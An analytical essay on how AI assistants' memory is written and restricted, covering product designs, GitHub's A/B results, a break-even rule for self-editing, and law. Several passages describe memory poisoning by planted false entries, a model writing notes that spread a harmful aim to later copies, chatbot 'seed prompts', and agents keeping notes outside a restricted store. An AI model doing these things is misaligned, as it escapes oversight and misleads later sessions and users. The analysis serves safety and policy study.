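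In September 2025 Anthropic added a memory summary for business customers, who had to turn it on in their settings (Anthropic, *Bringing memory to teams at work*). A model updated the summary every 24 hours. Anthropic extended the feature to Max and Pro subscribers starting in October 2025 and to free users in March 2026 (Anthropic, *Release notes*).

On July 10, 2026, Anthropic replaced the daily summary with separate entries that Claude reads and updates during a conversation. In August it extended the same memory to Cowork, where Claude does longer jobs such as building a slide deck. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a project deadline that moves to September. The next conversation starts with the new date, whereas the daily summary could have been a day behind. Memory is on by default for individual users, who can read, edit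 and delete every entry.

Claude now has self-editing memory in the strict sense, while OpenAI has moved most of ChatGPT's memory writing into the background. Neither company has published a comparison of the two designs, so their choices are weak evidence about which works better.

The change also meant that deleting a conversation no longer removed what Claude's memory had taken from it, as it had with the daily summary. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the new entries stay until someone deletes them separately. An entry can therefore remain after the only record anyone could check it against has been deleted.

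### GitHub Copilot

Copilot, the coding assistant from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, has a third design. GitHub (2026) considered a background service that would remove duplicates and resolve conflicts, but decided that it would be too complex and that its model calls would cost too much at GitHub's scale. Copilot instead checks entries when it reads them:

1. While working on a project, an agent notices something useful, for example that three files must always contain the same version number.
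2. It calls a tool that stores the fact, the reason it matters and citations to the relevant lines of code.
3. When a later session starts, the software puts the project's most recent entries into the prompt.
4. Before relying on an entry, the agent looks up the cited lines.
5. If the code contradicts the entry, the software's instructions encourage the agent to store a corrected version. If the entry is right and useful, the agent can store it again to renew its date.

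GitHub describes the fifth step both as storing a new version and as updating the old one, so it is unclear whether the wrong entry disappears at once. Either way, old entries expire automatically. GitHub (2026) set the limit at 28 days when it opened the feature to all paying users in January. By June, only entries unused for 28 days expired, so one that Copilot kept confirming could last much longer.

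Users had to turn on Copilot Memory in January, but in March GitHub announced that individual subscribers would have it unless they opted out (*Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026). Since May, Copilot has also stored personal preferences, such as how a programmer likes to describe changes. These are harder to check because the code can't show whether a preference is still current. GitHub says Copilot uses its best judgment in those cases.

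### Who may write

The table compares these designs with the stores that Anthropic offers to developers who build their own agents.

| Product | Who writes | What the writer may do | Default for individuals | User control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, saved list (2024) | The model, during a chat | Add entries | On | Read, delete, turn off |
| ChatGPT, new memory (2026) | A background process | Add, rewrite, drop | On | Correct or delete the summary, return to the list, turn off |
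| Claude, daily summary (2025) | A model, once a day | Rewrite the summary | Off at first launch, for businesses | Read, edit, pause, delete |
| Claude, entries (2026) | The acting model | Add and update, delete on request | On | Read, edit, delete, turn off for one chat |
| GitHub Copilot (2026) | The acting agent | Add entries and corrections | On since March 2026 | Review, delete, turn off |
| Anthropic's agent platform | The acting agent, developers | Everything, unless the store is read-only | Developer chooses; writable if unspecified | Developer decides |

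Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot all let a model write to memory without a request from the user, but they handle revision differently. Claude can revise old entries while it works. In ChatGPT, a background process does most of the revising. In Copilot, the agent can add corrections, but only people and an expiry rule delete entries. A rule that only stopped the acting agent from editing its memory would therefore require a redesign of Claude but would let ChatGPT's background process continue.

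### What GitHub measured

GitHub has published the clearest evidence that memory makes a product more useful. It ran A/B tests during developers' ordinary work, giving memory to some developers' agents but not to others'.

| Agent | Outcome | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Developers merged its proposed change into the project | 83% | 90% |
| Code review | Developers gave positive feedback on its comments | 75% | 77% |

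The share of proposed changes that developers did not merge fell from 17% to 10%. GitHub reports p-values below 0.00001 for both results but no sample sizes. If the groups were equal in size and each case was independent, a result that strong would require roughly 900 proposed changes per group in the first test and 18,000 rated comments per group in the second. The cases were probably not fully independent, because one developer may have contributed many of them. GitHub also does not explain how it assigned developers or projects to the groups.

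The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the tests compared memory only with no memory. They had no group in which people wrote the entries, a separate model curated them, or the agent could add entries but never correct them. The seven points are therefore a poor estimate of the loss a write restriction would cause. GitHub promotes Copilot's memory as a way to spend less time maintaining instruction files by hand, so a good human-written file might have provided part of the same benefit.

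Also, a merge shows only that a developer accepted the change. An agent that has learned a team's conventions will write code that looks more familiar, so developers may accept it more readily even if it has no fewer bugs.

GitHub ran two further tests before release. In one, agents filled a memory store while working through old tasks. GitHub deliberately included many entries from abandoned work, then had Copilot review a separate set of code changes. Precision, the share of its findings that were right, rose by 3%, and recall, the share of real problems it found, rose by 4%. GitHub gives no starting values, so these could be percentage points or relative increases.

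In the other test, GitHub planted false entries that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. The agents noticed the contradictions in every case and stored corrections. This is encouraging for a store that agents can write to, but the planted entries were easy to catch. A harder test would use a false entry that cites relevant code but misstates why the team wrote it that way, or one about something that code cannot confirm. The travel assistant would also have difficulty verifying a note about seat preferences, since it could check the note only against an earlier conversation or with the customer.

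GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports an 8.1% increase in positive feedback after a redesign of the review agent. Memory was one of several changes, along with better exploration of the project's code, so the increase is weak evidence of what memory alone contributed.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI tested how well ChatGPT used its memory but did not report whether users stayed longer or paid more. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* gives the scores. The 2025 system combined the saved list with the first version of dreaming, and the 2026 system uses only dreaming.

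| Internal test | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts about the user | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following the user's preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying accurate as time passes | 52.2% | 75.1% |

These results suggest that ChatGPT did not need to write notes during conversations for its memory to improve. But OpenAI had also made the background process much more capable, and it did not say whether the same model answered the questions in both years. The largest gain was on questions that depend on the passage of time, where rewriting old entries should help most. A store of dated entries that are never rewritten might have done as well, but OpenAI did not report testing one.

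The computing power needed for background writing affected who got the new memory. OpenAI offered it to free users only after cutting the amount needed to serve them by a factor of about five. Anthropic gives no measurements in its announcements of Claude's memory.

### Limits on writing

As the companies turned memory on for more people, they also limited what a model may do with it. Copilot shows a permission prompt when an agent tries to store an entry. GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026) describes a change that makes the prompt show whether only the user or everyone working on the project will be able to see the entry. This is a small-scale form of human approval, which would be expensive if a separate team of reviewers did it. The user already knows the context and can decide in seconds, though people who see many such prompts may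 stop reading them.

Since the same update, when a user asks Copilot to forget something, it directs them to the settings page, where a person has to delete the entry. Copilot also votes the entry down where voting is available.

Anthropic restricts the subjects Claude may write about in its memory. Claude saves information about health, religion, politics and similar topics only if the user allows it, and shows a notice each time. It never saves government ID numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even on request. These rules protect privacy, and Claude can still revise everything else in its memory.

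Anthropic recommends that developers limit write access for sessions that only need to read shared reference material. It says this makes it easier to see which sessions are making a store grow. When a store has outgrown its purpose, Anthropic suggests attaching it as read-only and giving the agent a new one for writing. An agent can use up to eight stores at once, so a developer can protect some of the agent's memory while still letting it write to the rest.

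The companies mostly explain these limits by citing privacy, outdated information and tidiness. Mem0 stopped overwriting entries because doing so lost context. None of the companies presents its limits as protection against an agent that falsifies its own record, although some of the limits would also help with that.

Claude also offers individual subscribers something close to a read-only design. Chat search and memory generation have separate settings, so subscribers can turn off memory generation and leave search on. Claude can then find old conversations but does not keep notes about them.

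### What business customers can turn off

Business customers get more cautious memory defaults than individuals, although this difference has begun to shrink. OpenAI has let Enterprise owners turn memory off since 2024. In ChatGPT for Healthcare and in Enterprise workspaces set up for regulated work, the new memory is off until an administrator makes it available, and OpenAI warns customers not to enter protected health information when using it.

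Copilot's memory is off for organizations until an administrator enables it, and individual members can then opt out. If several organizations pay for one person's subscription, GitHub uses memory only if all of them have enabled it. According to GitHub's *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Business, Enterprise* (2026), administrators can export stored preferences for an audit or delete them in bulk. A project's administrators can also turn memory off for that project, which stops Copilot from reading or storing facts about it but does not delete existing ones.

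GitHub has since changed its general policy for business customers. *GitHub Copilot Defaults Flip Oct 22*, by Convective, a consultancy that helps companies set up AI tools, explains that from October 22, 2026, GitHub would turn on finished features that an administrator had never configured. Features still in preview would remain opt-in. Copilot's memory was in preview in June, so the new policy would apply to it only once GitHub declared it finished.

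Microsoft's workplace assistant, also called Copilot, offers less control. It now learns about users from their Teams chats, meeting transcripts and emails. According to Topedia Blog's *Microsoft Copilot now uses work content for Enhanced Personalization* (2026), administrators and users can only turn this personalization on or off.

In August 2026, Anthropic kept memory off for Team and Enterprise customers until an owner enabled it. By November, memory was available in every organization unless an owner turned it off. Memory starts on for each member in most organizations created since October 31, while members of older organizations still have to turn it on themselves. Customers with health-data agreements, government customers and schools using Claude for Teachers are exceptions.

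In August, an owner who turned memory off also deleted every member's entries permanently. Now Claude keeps the entries but stops using them, and it can use them again if the owner turns memory back on. While memory is off, members can't view or delete their own entries. Owners can't view or edit an individual member's entries whether memory is on or off, but data exports include them, so an auditor can read what Claude has written.

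Chat search is on by default for paying customers, so members of older organizations who have never changed their settings have search without agent-written notes. Anthropic could compare them with members who turned memory on, though the two groups probably differ in other ways. It has not published such a comparison. Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub do not say in their announcements how many organizations keep memory off.

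## Whether competition will remove write restrictions

Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub now turn memory on by default for most individual users. A developer that forbade its agents to edit their memory would have to compete with products like these. The argument that it would lose has four premises:

1. Agents that edit their own memory are more useful than agents that can't.
2. Buyers notice the difference and pay for it.
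3. Developers who keep a restriction lose customers to those who drop it.
4. Nothing else, such as the law or the cost of errors, outweighs that loss.

If all four are true, write restrictions will disappear from commercial products even if every developer would prefer to keep them.

### Where the argument comes from

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern responds to a proposal to make AI safer by limiting it to giving answers, which people would check and act on. Gwern expects such "tools" to lose to agents, partly because people are slow. If people account for a share h of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. A trading firm whose human overseers cause half the delay can therefore at most double its speed by speeding up the rest.

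Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools because they can learn which data to look at and how to use resources such as long-term memories. An agent can always choose just to answer, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. By the same reasoning, a write restriction cannot make the best agent more capable, since an unrestricted agent can always choose not to write.

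Leike raises a similar concern in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, and suggests that even a 10% alignment tax might be prohibitive, especially for companies that sell access to models, because their customers can switch easily. Leike's example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less, though Leike notes that the products also differed in other ways.

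A few authors apply this reasoning to memory. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, compares an agent without memory to an office worker with severe amnesia, who can follow written instructions but never learns which mistakes are common. Herd expects agents that learn on the job to have a large economic advantage. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* predicts that developers will give models long-term memory because it is useful, and warns that keeping that memory readable to humans may be uncompetitive.

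These authors mostly argue that memory is valuable, not that the acting agent has to edit it. Herd's office worker, for example, would do much better with a searchable diary even if a colleague kept it. The first premise therefore needs separate evidence.

### Whether self-editing makes agents more useful

Gwern's claim that an agent can do at least as well as a tool holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. Current agents often fail to meet this condition when they manage their memory. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave coding agents full control over their notes, three of the four models ended up scoring no higher than they had without a memory.

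Developers may be able to fix this through training. In April 2025 Herd thought that agents were not yet competent enough to direct their own memory. A writer called HunterJay explains in *Prosaic Continual Learning* why the job is hard: a model has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy of itself would not, and guess how that copy will react to a note. HunterJay proposes training models for this directly:

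1. A model finishes a task and writes notes.
2. A fresh copy attempts another task with those notes. About 89% of the time the task is similar to the first, 10% of the time it is very different, and 1% of the time it is the same task.
3. The training rewards the model for the combined results, minus a penalty for long notes.

The model would learn from the different tasks when to ignore its notes. Over many rounds, it could also learn the same way to correct or remove bad notes. HunterJay had not tested the idea, but small models such as AtomMem have improved a lot through similar training.

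However, this training would also improve designs that a write restriction permits. In HunterJay's procedure, the model writes only after a task ends, and a fresh copy reads what it wrote. A company could train a separate curator in the same way and give the acting agent read-only access. Self-editing would then keep an advantage only when the agent needs a note during a task or a change must take effect before the curator next runs. The first premise is therefore plausible for very long tasks and for work that changes by the hour, but the evidence for it is weak for recalling conversations and reusing skills.

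### Whether buyers notice and pay

A small advantage is hard for a buyer to detect. Suppose an assistant with the best permitted memory completes 80% of its tasks and a self-editing one completes 83%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a buyer would have to try each assistant on about 2,600 tasks. If the self-editing assistant completed 90%, about 200 tasks each would be enough.

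Sellers can run such tests for their customers, as GitHub did, and advertise the results. Users also notice some failures without running tests, such as having to explain their seat preference again. But a log with good search would also prevent that failure, and users can't easily tell which design produced a correct answer.

Self-editing memory systems have often cost more to run than searching the log. Buyers can see the price, so competition on price could favor simpler memory.

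A company deciding whether to pay for self-editing can compare it with the best permitted design using this rule:

Δp × V > ΔC + q × H

Here Δp is the increase in the success rate and V is the value of a completed task. ΔC is the extra running cost per task, q is the added chance that a bad entry causes a loss, and H is the size of that loss. H covers only harm beyond the failed task, because Δp already reflects failures.

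The travel company might apply the rule to two jobs. The figures below are assumptions, and the three-point gain is about the most that agent-written notes seem to add to recall in histories of up to 100,000 tokens.

| | Choosing seats | Paying hotels and airlines |
|---|---|---|
| Added success rate | 3 points | 3 points |
| Value of a completed task | $2 | $50 |
| Gain per task | $0.06 | $1.50 |
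| Extra running cost | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Added chance of a loss from a bad entry | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Size of that loss | $30 | $20,000 |
| Expected loss per task | $0.015 | $4.00 |
| Net result of self-editing | +$0.025 | −$2.52 |

For seats, self-editing produces a net gain of only two and a half cents per booking, or $25,000 a year on a million bookings. For payments, one note with the wrong bank account could wipe out the gain from thousands of correct notes. Whether self-editing pays depends on how large a loss is compared with the value of a task. High stakes alone don't decide it, because they also raise the value of success. A loss is 15 times the value of a task for seats and 400 times for payments.

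Self-editing would pay for itself if bad entries caused fewer than about 1 extra loss in 13,500 payments. To be 95% confident that the true rate was this low, the company would need about 40,000 payments without such a loss. A cautious buyer would keep the restriction in the meantime, but a less cautious one might drop it and see only the gains for years.

### Whether developers who keep restrictions lose customers

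Some safety measures attract customers. Leike reports that most OpenAI customers preferred InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, to models of similar size without that training. On average, people rating the models' answers preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Write restrictions can also attract customers. When Mem0 stopped its software from overwriting entries, it advertised the change as an improvement.

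Memory also makes it harder to switch assistants. A customer whose assistant has a year of her travel history would have to move that history or start again without it. This gives a developer some protection if its product is slightly worse. But any kind of memory gives this protection, including a plain log.

The strongest pressure to remove write restrictions may come from open-source software. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers agents whose updates have no fixed limit, so they can drift arbitrarily far from the model the developer tested. The paper says companies are somewhat unlikely to sell such agents to the public, but it expects open-source developers to release them once this kind of learning is common. Companies could then be pushed to follow if the open-source agents were much more capable than their own. The paper is mainly about changes to a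 model's weights, its internal numerical settings, but the same pressure could apply to notes that agents edit.

Customers often already control whether a model can edit its notes, though. With Anthropic's memory tool, the customer's program saves any changes. If a model maker removed that tool, a customer could give the model an ordinary folder and instructions to keep notes in it. To prevent this, the model maker would have to forbid it in its contracts or train its models not to do it, and either would be hard to enforce.

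Competition to do research faster could also lead AI companies to lift write restrictions on their internal agents before lifting them in products. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes a future in which companies keep their least limited agents mostly for internal use and sell regular, tested snapshots of them. Customers would not see how the internal agents managed their memory.

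Developers may accept a large loss of performance in some internal work. Leike's example is using AI to do alignment research. If that research costs 1% as much as developing a new model, a 1,000% tax raises the figure to only 11%. Delays matter more, because the research has to keep up with the models. Developers could therefore keep a restriction that made alignment agents expensive more easily than one that made them slow.

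### False entries and who pays for them

Planted memories are one reason a buyer might want write restrictions. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Always-On Agents* that a false entry can enter memory during an ordinary session and cause harm much later, after the attacker has gone. Checking the current request for suspicious text would not catch the false entry.

Write restrictions solve only part of this problem, because an automatic log also stores whatever an attacker writes, and a search can return it. But the log records who wrote the text and when, while an agent that rewrites the text as a fact may drop the source. This risk raises q for self-editing in the break-even rule.

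The rule also leaves out harm to anyone other than the buyer. Redwood Research worries that a model that only occasionally has a harmful aim could write notes that make later copies more likely to share that aim. The chance of a large loss from this is tiny for a single travel company, but the total harm across all the companies that use the same model could be serious, and no buyer would count most of it when choosing a product. This is the best reason to expect the market to remove restrictions that society would want to keep.

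### Law, liability and agreements

Laws could make buyers and developers take such harm into account, but no law or voluntary commitment from 2026 appears to specifically limit an agent's ability to edit its own memory. The closest official documents give general advice about agents or apply data-protection law to them.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), published by six cybersecurity agencies from five countries, describes memory as one component of an agent system. CISA (2026), one of the six, announced it on May 1. According to TechInformed, the agencies advise organizations to start with low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data. Organizations following that advice would let agents choose seats before letting them make payments, whatever kind of memory the agents have.

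Spain's data-protection authority, the AEPD, is more specific about memory in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the authority wants organizations to separate an agent's memory by purpose, case or user, and to set strict limits on how long they keep it. A travel company that followed this advice could not let an assistant use notes about one customer when booking for another, but it could still let the assistant edit its notes about each customer.

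Another law firm, Freshfields, notes that people must be able to see, correct and erase data about themselves in an agent's memory. That rules out a store from which nobody can ever delete anything, but not one that people can change and agents can't. DeChant proposed the second kind, but admits some tension between letting users edit memories freely and keeping an accurate record.

Data-protection law could also make write restrictions a bigger disadvantage. The best designs allowed under these restrictions usually search a complete log, but Inside Privacy's *Spanish supervisory authority issues detailed guidance on agentic AI and GDPR compliance* warns that excessive logs create risks. If the travel company had to delete conversations after 90 days, a search in June would find nothing from January. A short note that the customer prefers aisle seats contains far less personal data, so the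 company might have grounds to keep it longer. A fixed program or a separate curator model could write that note, but if all models were banned from writing, only the program could.

Other European rules do not depend on who writes the memory. *Memory as cookies?* examines whether website cookie rules could apply to AI memory stored on a user's own device. If they did, a company would usually need the user's consent, whether an agent or a simple program wrote the entries. Forkast's *What is agent compliance* explains that the EU's AI Act classifies systems by risk, not by design. An agent that helps decide whom to hire is high-risk whether or not it edits its own memory. The duties for high-risk systems have been delayed to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

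Liability could have a larger effect than any rule about memory. If the travel company has to repay customers for its assistant's mistakes, H rises in the break-even rule. After a dispute, the company would also want a record that the assistant could not have changed. DeChant suggests that governments could inspect agents' memories to check that buyers are not using civilian technology for military purposes, perhaps as a condition of export. A memory that the agent could rewrite would be poor evidence, so companies that face audits have a reason to pay for a protected log. But they could keep that log and still let the agent edit separate notes.

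Insurance could turn a rare loss into a regular cost. In the payments example, an insurer that understood the risk would charge at least $4 more per task for a self-editing assistant, and the company would see that charge long before it suffered a loss. An insurer that couldn't estimate the risk might charge even more or refuse to cover it. It is unclear whether any insurer distinguishes between memory designs yet.

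Developers could also agree to keep a restriction. EA Forum's *Alignment tax* summarizes the researcher Paul Christiano's distinction between reducing an alignment tax and getting developers to accept it, for example by coordinating. An agreement about memory would be hard to monitor. A rival's users can see the entries in a memory list, but not whether a background process wrote them or what an internal agent does. Anyone who runs downloaded software could ignore the agreement. Redwood Research knew of no leading AI company whose safety policy or published research addressed the risk of harmful aims spreading through memory, so developers would have little existing work on which to base an agreement.

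It is easier to reduce the disadvantages of a write restriction. Better search, labels on outdated facts and skills that a separate agent writes overnight all help, and developers have commercial reasons to build them anyway.

### Notes outside the official store

A restriction can also stay in force but lose its effect. Suppose the travel company bars its assistant from writing to the memory store but lets it update support tickets. After a difficult call, the assistant writes in the ticket that the customer gets angry about overnight flights. The assistant reads the ticket in its next session. A manager notices that detailed tickets lead to better service and tells the assistant to write more in them. A year later, the tickets contain everything the company had wanted to keep out of the store.

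Nobody in this example tried to evade the rule. Any system works as memory if an agent can write to it in one task and read it in a later one. Redwood Research counts shared code and workplace chat on Slack as implicit forms of long-term memory. Ding and colleagues add lists of open tasks, calendar reminders, half-finished purchases and stored permissions. A reminder to "call the hotel on Friday" can cause an agent to act days later, though few people would call it a memory.

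People can carry notes between sessions too. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, which describes chatbot characters that encouraged users to share "seed prompts". Pasting one into a new chat brought the character back, so these chatbots influenced later conversations without writing to any memory store.

Notes scattered across emails and spreadsheets may be harder to oversee than notes in an official store. Anthropic keeps old versions of every entry in its developer platform's memory stores, but a sent email or a spreadsheet may have no version history that an auditor can search. A strict ban could therefore leave a company with agents that remember almost as much as before and a poorer record of what they remember.

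The company can limit this, but doing so makes the assistant somewhat less useful. It can show the assistant only the tickets of the customer it is serving, which stops notes from spreading between customers. It can mark every sentence that an agent wrote, so that later sessions don't treat an agent's guess as something the customer said. It could also hide the assistant's own earlier tickets, but then the assistant would have no record of what it had promised last week.

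### Which restrictions are likely to last

Write restrictions are likely to survive competition if they put little burden on buyers and are hard to bypass by accident. The table lists the most durable restrictions first and assumes that the software is always allowed to keep an automatic log.

| Rule | Cost to the buyer | Main weakness | Where it is likely to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents may add entries but not revise or delete them | Little, if software labels or hides outdated entries | False new entries | Most products |
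| People approve instructions that many agents share | A few cents per use | The same advice in unreviewed files | Companies with valuable, repeated tasks |
| Software deletes an agent's notes after each task | Little for recall, more for learning from experience | Notes in tickets, files and email | Short or confidential tasks |
| People approve every note about a customer | More than most notes are worth | Approval without reading | Accounts where errors are very expensive |
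| No model may write anything | Highest on tasks too long for the context window | Notes in tickets, files and email | Simple lookups and some high-risk work |

A ban on revising old entries is useful for both business and safety. Companies already keep old versions to undo mistakes, and a full history helps in a dispute. The main difficulty is that the memory keeps growing. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a model that reserves half of its million-token context window for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of notes for each, the other half is full after 50 days. HunterJay expects the next model to condense the notes. Under an append-only rule, that model could write a shorter set and leave the old notes in storage.

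Gwern's point about people being slow applies to human approval only when an agent has to wait for it. If a reviewer checks a new booking skill overnight, the agents keep using the old one. If someone has to approve a note before the assistant can finish a customer's booking, the delay affects every sale. A company required to approve each customer note would probably keep no notes and search its log instead.

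A rule that deletes an agent's notes after each task does little to restrict the agent on long projects, and customers would object if a travel assistant learned nothing from their previous trips. The rule makes more sense for legal or medical agents, which could breach confidentiality by carrying details from one case to the next.

A total ban on models writing to their own memory is simpler to check than a partial one, since any write is a violation. But it also gives up the most performance, so it creates the most pressure for exceptions.

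Developers might also replace write restrictions with safeguards that limit agents less. Redwood Research suggests asking the model itself to look for signs of trouble in its memory, repeating safety tests during use, and monitoring the agent's actions with a copy of the model that can't access the memory. It thinks these measures could remove much of the risk with little loss of capability if developers implement them well. However, the copy might miss problems that are only apparent to someone who has read the memory.

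Readable memory is more likely to last than most limits on who writes it. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* argues that once developers build software around text notes and use them to find out why an agent failed, switching to another format becomes difficult. The paper also calls for agents to save notes through visible commands and for people to be able to edit them, so its argument supports readable self-editing as much as a ban on self-editing. But HunterJay warns that training with a penalty for long notes might teach models to write in a dense style that people find hard to read.
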